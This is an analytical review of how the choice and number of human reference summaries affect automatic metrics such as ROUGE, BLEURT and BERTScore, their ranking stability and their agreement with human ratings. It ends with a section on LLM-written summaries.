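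Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how much scores vary within a text and how stable rankings are on SummEval, GUMSum and DUC 2004. Their paper, *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, is a version of *References Matter* under another title.

### Scores for a single text

For each document, they scored each human summary against the others and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores. On SummEval, this range averaged about 35 points for ROUGE-1 using the maximum score over the references. The machine summaries of an article, scored against all its references, had an average range of less than 20 points, and the range for the four LLMs was much smaller.

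These ranges come from groups of different sizes, and larger groups tend to have wider ranges. For values drawn from a normal distribution, the range averages 2.1 standard deviations for 4 values, 3.2 for 11 and 3.7 for 20. Group size therefore can't explain why the 11 human summaries vary more than the 20 machine summaries, but it partly explains why the LLMs vary so little. The scraped highlights are one of the 11 human summaries and often resemble the others least, so they probably widen the human range.

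The experiment changes the candidate rather than the reference, but its results are still relevant to references because ROUGE's F1 for two summaries is the same whichever one is the candidate. A human summary that scores low against the others would also give them low scores if it were the only reference. The ranges alone don't support Casola and colleagues' conclusion that system rankings must be highly sensitive to the references, since a reference that has little in common with any summary may lower all systems' scores by similar amounts.

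Human judges' scores also vary widely. At DUC 2001, changing the reference moved the coverage scores of 50-word summaries by 48% on average. The next year, Harman and Over kept the reference the same and changed the judge. Three people scored each summary, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores again averaged 48%. The largest gap among three scores tends to be about 1.5 times the gap between two, so judges probably mattered less than references. Still, some of the 2001 variation may have come from a judge's own inconsistency. ROUGE always gives the same score for the same candidate and references, so any change in its score for a fixed candidate comes from the references.

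### Scores for a whole test set

Averaging scores over many texts doesn't cancel the effect of the references if one source wrote all of them. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) scored the same English-to-Czech machine translations against four sets of human translations.

| Who wrote the reference | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
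| Ordinary agency, first set | 24.2 | 61.3 |
| Ordinary agency, second set | 31.5 | 66.1 |
| High-quality agency | 37.1 | 68.8 |
| Translation scholars | 27.3 | 64.5 |

The scholars' version was the best translation, but machine output scored lower against it than against the high-quality agency's. The scholars had restructured sentences to make them natural in Czech, while the machine output stayed closer to the English. When editors revised the high-quality agency's translation, BLEU fell from 37.1 to 31.0 and BLEURT from 68.8 to 64.9. A low score can therefore come from a more careful reference or from a worse system.

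These averages don't show whether the systems' rankings changed. The first set of references could especially affect the rankings because it consists largely of edited output from one of the competing systems, so it is likely to share more wording with that system than with its rivals.

For summaries, Harman and Over looked for such favouritism in the DUC 2003 task with four judges, each of whom used their own reference. The highest and lowest of the four scores for a summary differed by 69% on average. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes, showed a strong effect of the judge, meaning that some judges, using their own references, gave higher scores than others. The interaction between judge and system was not significant (p = 0.29), although Harman and Over's text describes it as significant. The interaction between system and document set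 was clearly significant, which means that different systems did well on different texts.

### Rankings from a single reference

Unlike a human judge, ROUGE scores a summary by its wording, so a reference can favour a system that happens to use the same phrases. To measure how much this changes rankings, Casola and colleagues draw references at random 100 times and average Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings. In the simplest case, they draw one reference per document.

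Tau is easiest to read as a count of pairs. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) prefers it for that reason, since researchers mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better. Without ties, two rankings order (1 − tau)/2 of the pairs differently. SummEval has 20 systems here, 16 older ones and four LLMs, so there are 190 pairs.

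| Metric | SummEval, average tau | Pairs in a different order, of 190 | SummEval, lowest tau | GUMSum, average tau | DUC 2004, average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 59 | −0.27 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 47 | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 42 | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 36 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 23 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
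| BLEURT | 0.86 | 13 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

If two researchers each scored the systems in SummEval using ROUGE-1 with one random reference per article, they would order about a quarter of all pairs of systems differently. In the worst of the 100 draws, their rankings would be essentially unrelated. With BLEURT, they would order about 7% of pairs differently.

Casola and colleagues recommend metrics based on language models when a dataset has only one reference, and METEOR as a cheap alternative. The results for BLEURT and METEOR on SummEval support this, but those for BERTScore depend on which systems it ranks. For the 16 older systems alone, its average tau is 0.68, and for the four LLMs alone it is 0.62, yet for all 20 together it is 0.79. The reason lies in the pairs that combine an older system with an LLM. Of the 190 pairs, 120 contain two older systems, 6 contain two LLMs and 64 are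 mixed, so the published averages imply a tau for the mixed pairs:

| Metric | Two older systems | Two LLMs | One of each (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| METEOR | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.62 | about 1 |
| BLEURT | 0.79 | 0.80 | about 1 |

The implied figures are rough, because the published figures they come from are rounded and based on random draws. They still indicate that BERTScore and BLEURT put an older system and an LLM in the same order almost every time. These pairs make up a third of the total, so they raise the overall stability of both metrics. A researcher comparing systems of the same generation should expect stability closer to that in the first two columns, where BERTScore's lead over ROUGE is much smaller.

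### Systems of nearly equal quality

A stable ranking isn't always possible. If two systems are equally good, a ranking still has to put one ahead of the other, so we should expect their order to change from one draw of references to the next. These reversals reflect the tie.

Suppose that system A beats system B with probability p when the references are drawn at random. Two independent draws agree on their order with probability p² + (1 − p)² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference between the two is what the pair adds to the expected tau, on a scale where 1 means certain agreement:

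p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A coin toss (p = 0.5) adds nothing. Even a system that wins 84% of the draws adds only 0.47.

The probability p depends on the gap between the systems and the number of texts. Suppose A leads B by 0.8 points on average over all references, and the difference on a single text has a standard deviation of 8 points across references. The average difference over n texts then has a standard deviation of 8/√n.

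| Texts | Standard deviation of the average difference | p | Contribution to tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (as in GUMSum) | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 100 (as in SummEval) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 489 (as in DUC 2004) | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The ranking of the same two systems under the same metric looks unstable on one dataset and very stable on another, only because the number of texts differs. Casola and colleagues suspect that DUC 2004 gives stable rankings because its summaries are so short, but the number of texts in it explains the stability at least as well.

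The LLMs also differed more on DUC 2004. With all references in use, their ROUGE-1 scores there ran from 37.4 to 47.7, against 35.9 to 37.5 on SummEval. All seven metrics in the table of average taus put the four LLMs in the same order on DUC 2004 (Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen, Llama), while on GUMSum GPT-4o came first on ROUGE-1 and last on BERTScore. BERTScore's stability across the datasets follows the size of the gap between its best and worst LLM:

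| Dataset | Texts | Gap between best and worst LLM, in BERTScore points | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUMSum | 48 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| SummEval, LLMs only | 100 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| DUC 2004 | 489 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

BERTScore gave four systems on GUMSum almost the same score, so the choice of reference decided their order. Its 0.17 therefore need not mean that the metric is erratic. But a paper that ranked these LLMs by BERTScore with one reference would still be reporting a ranking little better than chance.

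Tau is also coarse with so few systems. Random orderings of four systems have an average tau of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.49, and BERTScore's taus on GUMSum have a standard deviation of 0.48.

The tables of Casola and colleagues happen to allow a check on how precise their averages are. With one reference, the maximum and the mean are the same number, so ROUGE should be equally stable under both rules, and any difference must come from the random draws. For SummEval's 20 systems, the results under the two rules differ by at most 0.01. On GUMSum, ROUGE-2 has an average tau of 0.42 under one rule and 0.35 under the other. Sampling could easily explain the difference there between ROUGE-L's 0.35 and BLEU's 0.28, but the difference between BLEURT's 0.86 and BERTScore's 0.17 is far too large for that.

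### Stability for the wrong reasons

BLEURT's 0.86 on GUMSum is harder to explain by gaps and sample sizes, since ROUGE and BERTScore did much worse on the same summaries. One explanation is that BLEURT can match paraphrases. A less favorable one is that part of its score depends on the candidate alone, because its training tied its scores to fluency, and a summary's fluency doesn't change with the reference. METEOR could gain stability in a similar way, because it weights recall heavily and so rewards longer candidates under most references.

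Scoring the same candidates against references for other texts could tell the two explanations apart. If the ranking stayed the same, the references would be contributing little to it.

Agreement with human ratings needs to be tested separately. On GUMSum, with all references, BLEURT scored GPT-4o highest of the four LLMs, but the student judges rated GPT-4o lowest of the four on coherence and relevance.

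### Adding references

Stability generally improves with more references, but not equally for all metrics. On SummEval, ROUGE with the maximum score taken over the references needs 5 to 10 references to become about as stable as BERTScore with one. BLEURT and METEOR are already stable with one reference, so they have less room to improve. Casola and colleagues find the trends on GUMSum and DUC 2004 harder to interpret, which they attribute to having only four systems.

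Part of the improvement is built into the method. The draws come from a fixed pool of N references, so two draws of k references share k²/N references on average, or a fraction k/N of each draw. When k equals N, both draws contain every reference, so tau is 1 for any metric.

For mean aggregation, sampling theory gives the size of the effect. Let S be the standard deviation of a candidate's scores across references. The average over k references drawn from the pool has a standard error of

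(S/√k) · √(1 − k/N)

while the average over k references by new writers has a standard error of S/√k. The table compares the two for SummEval's 11 references, in units of S.

| References drawn | Share that two draws have in common | Standard error, drawn from the pool | Standard error, new writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

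With ten references, the draws understate the real uncertainty by a factor of more than three. The maximum has a different formula but the same flaw. This weakens the comparison between ROUGE and BERTScore, because ROUGE's figures for five to ten references are inflated, while BERTScore's figure for one reference hardly is. If each draw used new writers, ROUGE would probably need more than five to ten references to catch up.

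The effect is stronger in smaller pools. On DUC 2004, where most texts have four references, two draws of a single reference pick the same one for about a quarter of the documents, which adds a little to the high taus there. Two draws of three references from four always share at least two.

Owczarzak and Dang (2009), in *Evaluation of automatic summaries*, avoided this problem by comparing only sets with no reference in common. They used Pyramid scores from TAC 2008 and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. System scores based on one reference per topic correlated at 0.98 with scores based on a different one, and scores from two references correlated at 0.99 with scores from the other two. The method can test only sets of at most half the references, here two of four.

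These correlations are not directly comparable with Kendall's taus, which are usually lower on the same data. They still fit Harman and Over's finding that human judgements of content rank systems consistently over dozens of texts. Pyramid scores of single summaries are much less stable. Nenkova and Passonneau had found that they could move by 0.5 depending on who wrote the one reference. Averaging over 48 topics removes most of that movement, as long as a person does the matching.

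#### More references or more texts

Owczarzak and Dang also kept all four references and changed the topics. Pyramid scores based on 24 topics correlated at 0.85 with scores based on the other 24 for the first type of summary at TAC 2008, and at 0.90 for the second type, which reported only new developments. With 12 topics in each set, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.82. The choice of texts therefore changed the system scores more than the choice of references did, though the comparison of references averaged over all 48 topics. This agrees with the interaction between system and document set at DUC 2003.

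Anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between more references and more test sentences. Findings from translation research conflict on how many sentences an extra reference can replace. Zhang and Vogel (2004), whom Owczarzak and Dang cite, found that one additional reference makes up for the loss of only 10 to 15% of the test data, and they preferred more sentences. Bojar and colleagues (2013), whom Zouhar and Bojar cite, found that 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references can be as good as 3,000 sentences with one. The smaller set would need at most 1,400 human translations instead of 3,000. Neither result measures the trade-off for summaries, where references differ in content as well as wording.

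### Maximum against mean

Casola and colleagues found that ROUGE rankings are more stable with the mean score across references than with the maximum, especially when there are many references. With more than three references, mean ROUGE-L is more stable than BERTScore on SummEval, and mean ROUGE-2 becomes the second most stable metric on GUMSum.

The normal model from the previous section predicts this kind of advantage. The mean becomes more precise with each added reference, while one unusually similar reference can still raise the maximum even when there are many others. The table gives the standard deviation of a candidate's score across random reference sets, again in units of S and assuming a new writer for every reference.

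| References | Mean | Maximum | Jackknifed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Going from one reference to ten cuts the noise of the mean by two thirds and that of the maximum by about two fifths. The last column matters because Casola and colleagues note that their ROUGE software applies the jackknife when there are several references, so their "maximum" is a jackknifed maximum. With two references this equals the mean, so the two rules can give different scores only with three or more references.

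The table shows the noise in one candidate's score. A ranking depends on the differences between systems, and some of the noise cancels in those differences because all systems are scored against the same references. The maximum could also separate two systems more widely than the mean does, if one system's summaries are often close to one of the references. But the mean performed better on these datasets, which suggests that any wider separation doesn't make up for the maximum's extra noise.

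Outside summarisation, the rule for combining references matters less when the references resemble one another. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) compared ways of combining several corrected versions of a sentence in Chinese and several European languages. Using several references helped less in Estonian and Ukrainian than in the other languages. The Ukrainian references agreed more closely, and Estonian grammar leaves fewer interchangeable ways to correct a sentence. Across the corpora, the rules differed less once there were enough references to cover the acceptable corrections.

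### Other tasks and languages

Outside English news, the clearest evidence that a reference can favour one candidate comes from a task that allows much less freedom than summarisation. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), who work for the company Centific, studied a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two annotators had marked each text independently. The researchers treated the two sets of markings as the outputs of two systems, A and B, and scored them against both the benchmark's own answer key and a fresh annotation by expert reviewers, which was available for 2,628 texts.

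| | Benchmark's answer key | Expert reviewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of A | 91.6 | 86.7 | 4.95 |
| F1 of B | 88.8 | 86.8 | 2.00 |
| A's lead over B | 2.8 | −0.1 | 2.95 |

Both scores fell with the experts' reference, but A's fell by about three points more (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.9), which erased its clear lead. In Hindi, A led by 4.0 points with the answer key and trailed by 1.3 with the experts' reference. The change in the margin is statistically significant, but B's 1.3-point lead is not, so the Hindi data don't establish that B was better.

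The cause was a default in the software that built the answer key. When the annotators disagreed and no third person resolved it, the software kept A's version 98.7% of the time, so the answer key was partly copied from one of the outputs being scored. Summarisation has the same weakness whenever a reference is based on a competing system's output, as with the edited machine translations in the Czech data. The size of the effect doesn't apply to ROUGE scores of summaries, because the "systems" here were people and the bias came from one company's software.

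Evidence from dialogue systems is harder to interpret. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) grouped inputs by how many references they had. On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, BLEU and an embedding-based metric gave similar scores regardless of the number of references. On two other dialogue datasets, MultiWOZ and EMPATHIC, scores fell as the number of references rose. The proposed explanation is that references in those two datasets differ more in words and meaning.

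However, adding references to a fixed candidate can lower its BLEU score only through the brevity penalty. The comparison used different inputs, so those with many references may have been harder, for instance because they allow many unrelated replies. To isolate the effect of the references, an experiment has to score the same candidates against different references, as Casola and colleagues did for their rankings.

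## Do more references bring the scores closer to human judgement?

Adding references generally makes rankings more stable and brings scores closer to human ratings. When researchers compare systems by their average scores, though, the gain is small, comes mostly from the second reference, and is smaller than the gain from adding texts. Extra references matter more when scoring a single summary, because there is no averaging over texts to offset an unusual reference. Most of the evidence comes from systems that predate LLMs, so the correlations below don't tell us how well the metrics work on current summaries.

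### Summaries from 2001 to 2003

Lin tested ROUGE on three years of DUC data. For each task, Lin averaged each system's ROUGE scores and its human coverage scores, then computed Pearson's r between the two sets of averages. Lin did this once with a single reference per text and once with all the available references. The table gives both correlations.

| Task | Systems | Summaries per system | References | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
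|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 1, then 3 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 1, then 2 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| One article, about 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 1, then 4 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 1, then 3 | 0.48, 0.53 | 0.55, 0.59 | 0.49, 0.56 |
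| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 1, then 2 | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.62, 0.65 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 1, then 4 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.53 |

With 12 systems, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.95, so a rise of 0.03 in one task is weak evidence. But ROUGE-2's correlation rose in five of the six tasks and stayed at 0.99 in the other.

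Extra references improved correlation with human judgement most for long n-grams. In the 2003 multi-document task, using four references instead of one raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.76 for ROUGE-3 and from 0.37 to 0.62 for ROUGE-4, but did not change it for ROUGE-1. A single reference seldom contains the same four-word sequences as a good candidate, so each extra reference adds matches that ROUGE-4 would otherwise miss. Single words can be matched even with one reference.

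Extra references made no difference for the headline-length summaries. Lin attributes this to the 624 summaries per system, because averaging over so many texts had already cancelled most of the error from individual references. ROUGE-2's correlation with the judges still reached only 0.76, so the remaining disagreement had some other cause.

Setting ROUGE to ignore common words such as "the" and "of" sometimes helped more than adding references. In the 2001 task of summarising several articles, two additional references raised ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgement from 0.48 to 0.53, while ignoring common words raised it to 0.86 with a single reference.

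Extra references brought ROUGE closer to the DUC judges' ratings, but the judges consulted only one manual summary, so their ratings depended on one writer's choices. Ratings that don't depend on a reference are a better test, and NIST later collected them.

### The number of texts

In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin varied both the number of texts and the number of references, using 142 articles and 26 topics from DUC 2001. For each sample size N, Lin drew N summaries per system at random with replacement, averaged each system's scores, correlated these averages with the human averages, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the mean correlation for ROUGE-1 on single articles, after stemming and removing common words.

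| Articles | 1 reference | 2 references | 3 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 31 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 136 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

With one reference, going from 31 to 136 articles raised the correlation by 0.23. At 31 articles, going from one reference to three raised it by 0.03. Lin called the number of samples "the dominating factor".

Lin also calculated how many articles are needed for the correlation to be reliably above zero, given its confidence interval. This is a weak requirement for a metric. ROUGE-1 needed 86 articles with one reference and 71 with three. ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words and pairs of words at most four words apart, needed 86 and 66. Using three references therefore reduced the number of articles by 15 to 20, but for ROUGE-1 it raised the number of human summaries from 86 to 213.

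Two references sometimes did better than three in the table. Lin suspected that many references could do harm if the metric ignored what they had in common, as Hori and colleagues had found with summaries of Japanese television news. Three references were too few to test this properly. The differences in the table are also small enough that they could come from who wrote the third summary for each article.

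Translation researchers reached a similar result by another route. Zhang and Vogel (2004), in *Measuring Confidence Intervals for the Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics*, redrew the 878 sentences of a Chinese–English test set 2,000 times and recorded how far the scores of seven systems moved. For one system's score on the NIST metric, a variant of BLEU that gives rare n-grams more weight, they report these 95% intervals, relative to the score itself:

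| Share of the sentences | 1 reference | 2 references | 4 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±3.0% | ±2.6% | ±2.4% |
| 100% | ±2.1% | ±2.0% | ±1.7% |

One reference for every sentence gave a narrower interval than four references for half the sentences, although the second option takes twice as many translations. Doubling the number of sentences narrows the interval by about 30%, as the square-root rule for averages predicts, while a second reference narrowed it by about 8%. These figures measure how precise a score is, not how well it agrees with human judgement, so they support Lin's result only indirectly.

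### TAC 2008

At TAC 2008, judges rated the "responsiveness" of each summary from 1 to 5, based on how well it answered a request for information and how well it read. They did not compare the summaries with a reference, so these ratings are a fairer measure than DUC's coverage scores.

Owczarzak and Dang had four references for each of 48 topics. Picking one reference per topic gives 4⁴⁸ reference sets, too many to try, so they drew 1,000 at random. For each draw, they scored all the systems and correlated the system averages with responsiveness. They then averaged the 1,000 correlations. They did the same with two and three references per topic. The table shows the results for the initial summaries, each of which covered ten articles. BE, or Basic Elements, is an automatic metric that compares pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a noun and its adjective.

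| References per topic | Pyramid (manual) | ROUGE-2 | BE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.820 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.830 | 0.817 |

The second reference accounted for about two thirds of ROUGE-2's total gain in agreement with human judgement. BE gained the most. The Pyramid method gained the least, probably because its human annotators recognise paraphrases. In the DUC 2007 data, ROUGE-2's agreement rose only from 0.868 to 0.880, and most of the increases were too small to be significant.

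A simple model explains why the gains shrink. Suppose that a system's average score with k references equals the score it would get against an unlimited number of references, plus a random error whose variance falls in proportion to 1/k. The correlation with human ratings is then

r_k = r_∞ / √(1 + c/k)

where r_∞ is the correlation with unlimited references and c is the error variance with one reference, divided by the real variance between systems. Fitting the formula to the ROUGE-2 figures for one and four references gives r_∞ = 0.84 and c = 0.09. It then predicts 0.821 for two references and 0.827 for three, within about 0.001 of what Owczarzak and Dang observed. By this estimate, even unlimited references would have added only 0.01 to the correlation with four. The rest of the gap between ROUGE-2 and the judges comes from what ROUGE-2 measures, and from noise in the ratings.

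That noise is large enough that average responsiveness on 24 topics correlated at only 0.85 with average responsiveness on the other 24. For the update summaries, which reported only new developments, ROUGE-SU4 on one topic correlated better with responsiveness on all 48 topics (0.56) than the judges' responsiveness scores on one topic did (0.45).

Owczarzak and Dang then kept all four references and varied the number of topics, always comparing with the ratings on all 48.

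| Topics | Pyramid (manual) | ROUGE-2 | BE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.727 | 0.690 | 0.623 |
| 12 | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.712 |
| 24 | 0.868 | 0.804 | 0.776 |
| 36 | 0.889 | 0.821 | 0.802 |
| 48 | 0.900 | 0.830 | 0.817 |

Going from 6 to 48 topics raised ROUGE-2 by 0.14, five times the gain from three additional references. The gains level off after about 36 topics, and Owczarzak and Dang concluded that TAC could have dropped 12 of its 48 topics without losing much stability. Part of this levelling off occurs because the ratings come from the same 48 topics, so a sample of 45 shares nearly all of them.

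### Scores of single translations

Averages over a test set hide much of how references affect individual scores. Zouhar and Bojar computed Kendall's tau between each metric's scores and human ratings for single sentences, using the four sets of Czech references whose scores differed so much in the previous section. One of their metrics, COMET, is a neural network that can compare a translation with the source sentence as well as with a reference.

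| Metric | Lowest single set | Highest single set | All four, mean | All four, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| BLEURT | 0.156 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.197 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.192 |
| Average of six metrics | 0.129 | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

BLEU gained most from using all four sets, but it started from a very low level. BLEURT and COMET, which already give credit for paraphrases, hardly gained. On average, the mean and the maximum did equally well, but the maximum was slightly better for BLEU and slightly worse for BLEURT and COMET. With the maximum, those two even did worse than with the best single set.

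Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from a larger pool that included edited versions of all four sets. The correlation with human judgement rose clearly up to about three references and stopped improving after about seven. This result is for translation, and the gains might continue for longer with summaries, whose references also differ in content.

The quality of the references mattered as well as their number. The most careful translations, by translation scholars, averaged 0.147 across the six metrics, while the high-quality agency's averaged 0.154, probably because the scholars' freer sentences were harder to match. Adding even the worst set to the best-scoring one raised the average from 0.154 to 0.161.

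Editing existing references helped about as much as adding new ones. After professional translators edited the worst set, it reached 0.154, level with the best unedited set. The high-quality agency's set, edited by bilingual people with no translation training, reached 0.165 on its own, while all four unedited sets together reached 0.166. The test covers one language pair and few sentences, so differences of 0.01 or less mean little. But editing usually costs less than a new translation, so it is worth trying in summarisation.

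### Scores of single summaries

SummEval has expert ratings of summaries from 16 systems dating from 2017 to 2019, which allows the same test on summaries. In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues scored the summaries against every possible set of k references and averaged the correlations with the ratings. More references consistently improved the correlation for single summaries, but it stayed weak. On GUMSum, where LLMs wrote the summaries, more references did not improve the correlation.

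The best metric depended on which quality the experts rated. BERTScore followed the ratings of coherence, fluency and relevance most closely. METEOR and the mean version of ROUGE did better on consistency with the article.

The correlations with consistency need careful interpretation, because none of these metrics compares the summary with the article. Fabbri and Kryściński, who collected the ratings, suggest that the high correlations came from systems that copied much of their wording. Copied sentences are nearly always factually correct, and they share long n-grams with references that stay close to the article. The average length of the passages a summary copies, which is measured without references, correlated at 0.65 with consistency across systems but at only 0.29 with relevance. For systems that write in their own words, overlap with references may be a much weaker indicator of factual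 accuracy.

The ranking of the metrics also changed with the number of references. With one reference, BLEURT usually followed the human ratings less closely than ROUGE did, but with more references it followed them more closely than the n-gram metrics did. BLEURT gave the most stable rankings of systems with a single reference, although it was then one of the weaker metrics for judging individual summaries.

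At the system level, correlations were higher and usually rose with more references. The exception was ROUGE with the maximum score across references, especially for consistency. Casola and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that the maximum stays noisy and increasingly favours systems with variable scores, and neither effect is related to factual accuracy.

Averaging over all reference sets may understate how much extra references help ordinary users of CNN/Daily Mail, who have only the scraped highlights. These make up one in eleven of the single references in this analysis. The experts gave the highlights 3.77 out of 5 for relevance, lower than 10 of the 17 systems they rated, and 3.26 for coherence. Similarity to the highlights is therefore a poor sign of quality, and replacing or supplementing them probably helps more than adding a second good reference to a first.

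The results also depend on who rates the summaries. Fabbri and Kryściński found almost no correlation between the crowd workers' ratings and the experts'. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.41 in the first round and reached an acceptable 0.71 only after a second round in which they could see one another's scores. When raters disagree with each other, adding references can't bring a metric close to their ratings.

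### Dividing a fixed budget

We can use the published tables to compare two ways of using the same writing effort. Each row below compares reference sets that took the same number of human summaries, or nearly so.

| Data and metric | Human summaries | More texts | More references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2001, ROUGE-1 | 136 or 138 | 136 articles, 1 each: 0.83 | 46 articles, 3 each: 0.71 |
| DUC 2001, ROUGE-SU4 | 136 or 138 | 136 articles, 1 each: 0.85 | 46 articles, 3 each: 0.73 |
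| TAC 2008, ROUGE-2 | 48 | 48 topics, 1 each: 0.803 | 12 topics, 4 each: 0.762 |
| TAC 2008, ROUGE-2 | 96 | 48 topics, 2 each: 0.820 | 24 topics, 4 each: 0.804 |

Using more texts gave the higher correlation in all 16 comparisons that the TAC data allow, which cover four metrics, two kinds of summary and two budgets. The design of both experiments somewhat favours using more texts. In Lin's, having fewer articles also meant that the human averages came from fewer summaries, which lowered the correlation further. In Owczarzak and Dang's, the human ratings covered exactly the 48 topics used.

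The reason is easy to derive. Let T be the variance, from text to text, of the difference between two systems' scores, and let R be the additional variance that comes from the choice of a reference. With n texts and k references for each, the average difference has a variance of

(T + R/k) / n

If the budget pays for B references in total, then n = B/k and the variance is (k·T + R)/B. This grows with k, so one reference per text gives the lowest variance when references are the only cost.

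Texts can have costs of their own, however, above all when people also rate the systems' output on each one. If each text costs d before anyone writes a reference, and each reference costs r, the variance is smallest at

k = √((R/T) · (d/r))

Zhang and Vogel's intervals imply that R and T were about equal for a single translation system's score. If the same held for differences between summarisation systems, it would be worth collecting three references per text when a text costs nine times as much as a reference, and one when they cost the same. Nobody has measured the ratio of R to T for modern summaries, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the exact number of references. It also assumes that scores are averaged over references, because the noise in a maximum falls more slowly than 1/k.

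In contrast, Bojar and colleagues' 2013 translation results favoured a small test set with several references per sentence. But those results concern BLEU and an older generation of translation systems, and the comparisons on summaries don't support them.

When the texts are already fixed, a budget can go toward better references or more of them. Zouhar and Bojar wrote a program that starts with the cheapest reference for every sentence, then repeatedly adds a reference or replaces one with a better one until the budget is spent. When the budget was two or three times the cost of the cheapest full set, better references for some sentences worked better than a second reference for all of them. With larger budgets, several references per sentence became more worthwhile, and a mixture of cheap and expensive references worked best.

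For ranking summarisation systems, it therefore makes sense to cover more texts first, add a second reference when extra texts become expensive or stop helping, and expect little from a third or fourth. For judging individual summaries, it makes more sense to put extra references first. Lin defends single references for comparing systems but accepts that developers need several to find out what went wrong in a particular summary.

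## Do the metrics still work on summaries written by LLMs?

Similarity to a reference tracks quality only when the reference is better than the candidate. Suppose we rate quality from 1 to 5 and the reference is a 4. A metric that measured only distance from the reference would correctly rank a candidate rated 3 above one rated 2. But it would give a candidate rated 5 the same score as the one rated 3, because both are one point from the reference.

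Real metrics also respond to wording and to the choice of facts. A garbled or irrelevant summary has little in common with any sensible reference, so it deservedly scores low. When every candidate is competent, most of the remaining differences don't make a summary better or worse.

### LLM and human summaries on GUMSum

The three students who rated GUMSum's summaries for Casola and colleagues also picked the best and worst summary of each document from nine, four written by LLMs and five by people. The last row of the table gives the average for one human summary.

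| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

Ten of the 16 LLM averages equal or exceed the human average, and Claude's do so on all four criteria. Many of the gaps are tiny, though, and individual ratings had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.0, so Claude's lead of 0.04 in relevance is negligible, while its lead of 0.21 in coherence is probably real. LLMs wrote 44% of the summaries and received 56% of the votes for best, but also 47% of the votes for worst. They were therefore about as good as the human writers, which undermines the idea that a human reference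 is the standard summaries should approach.

On these summaries, Casola and colleagues found weak or no correlation between any metric and the ratings of individual summaries, however many references they used. In their results, more references consistently brought scores closer to human judgement only for SummEval's older systems, though their conclusion omits this limit.

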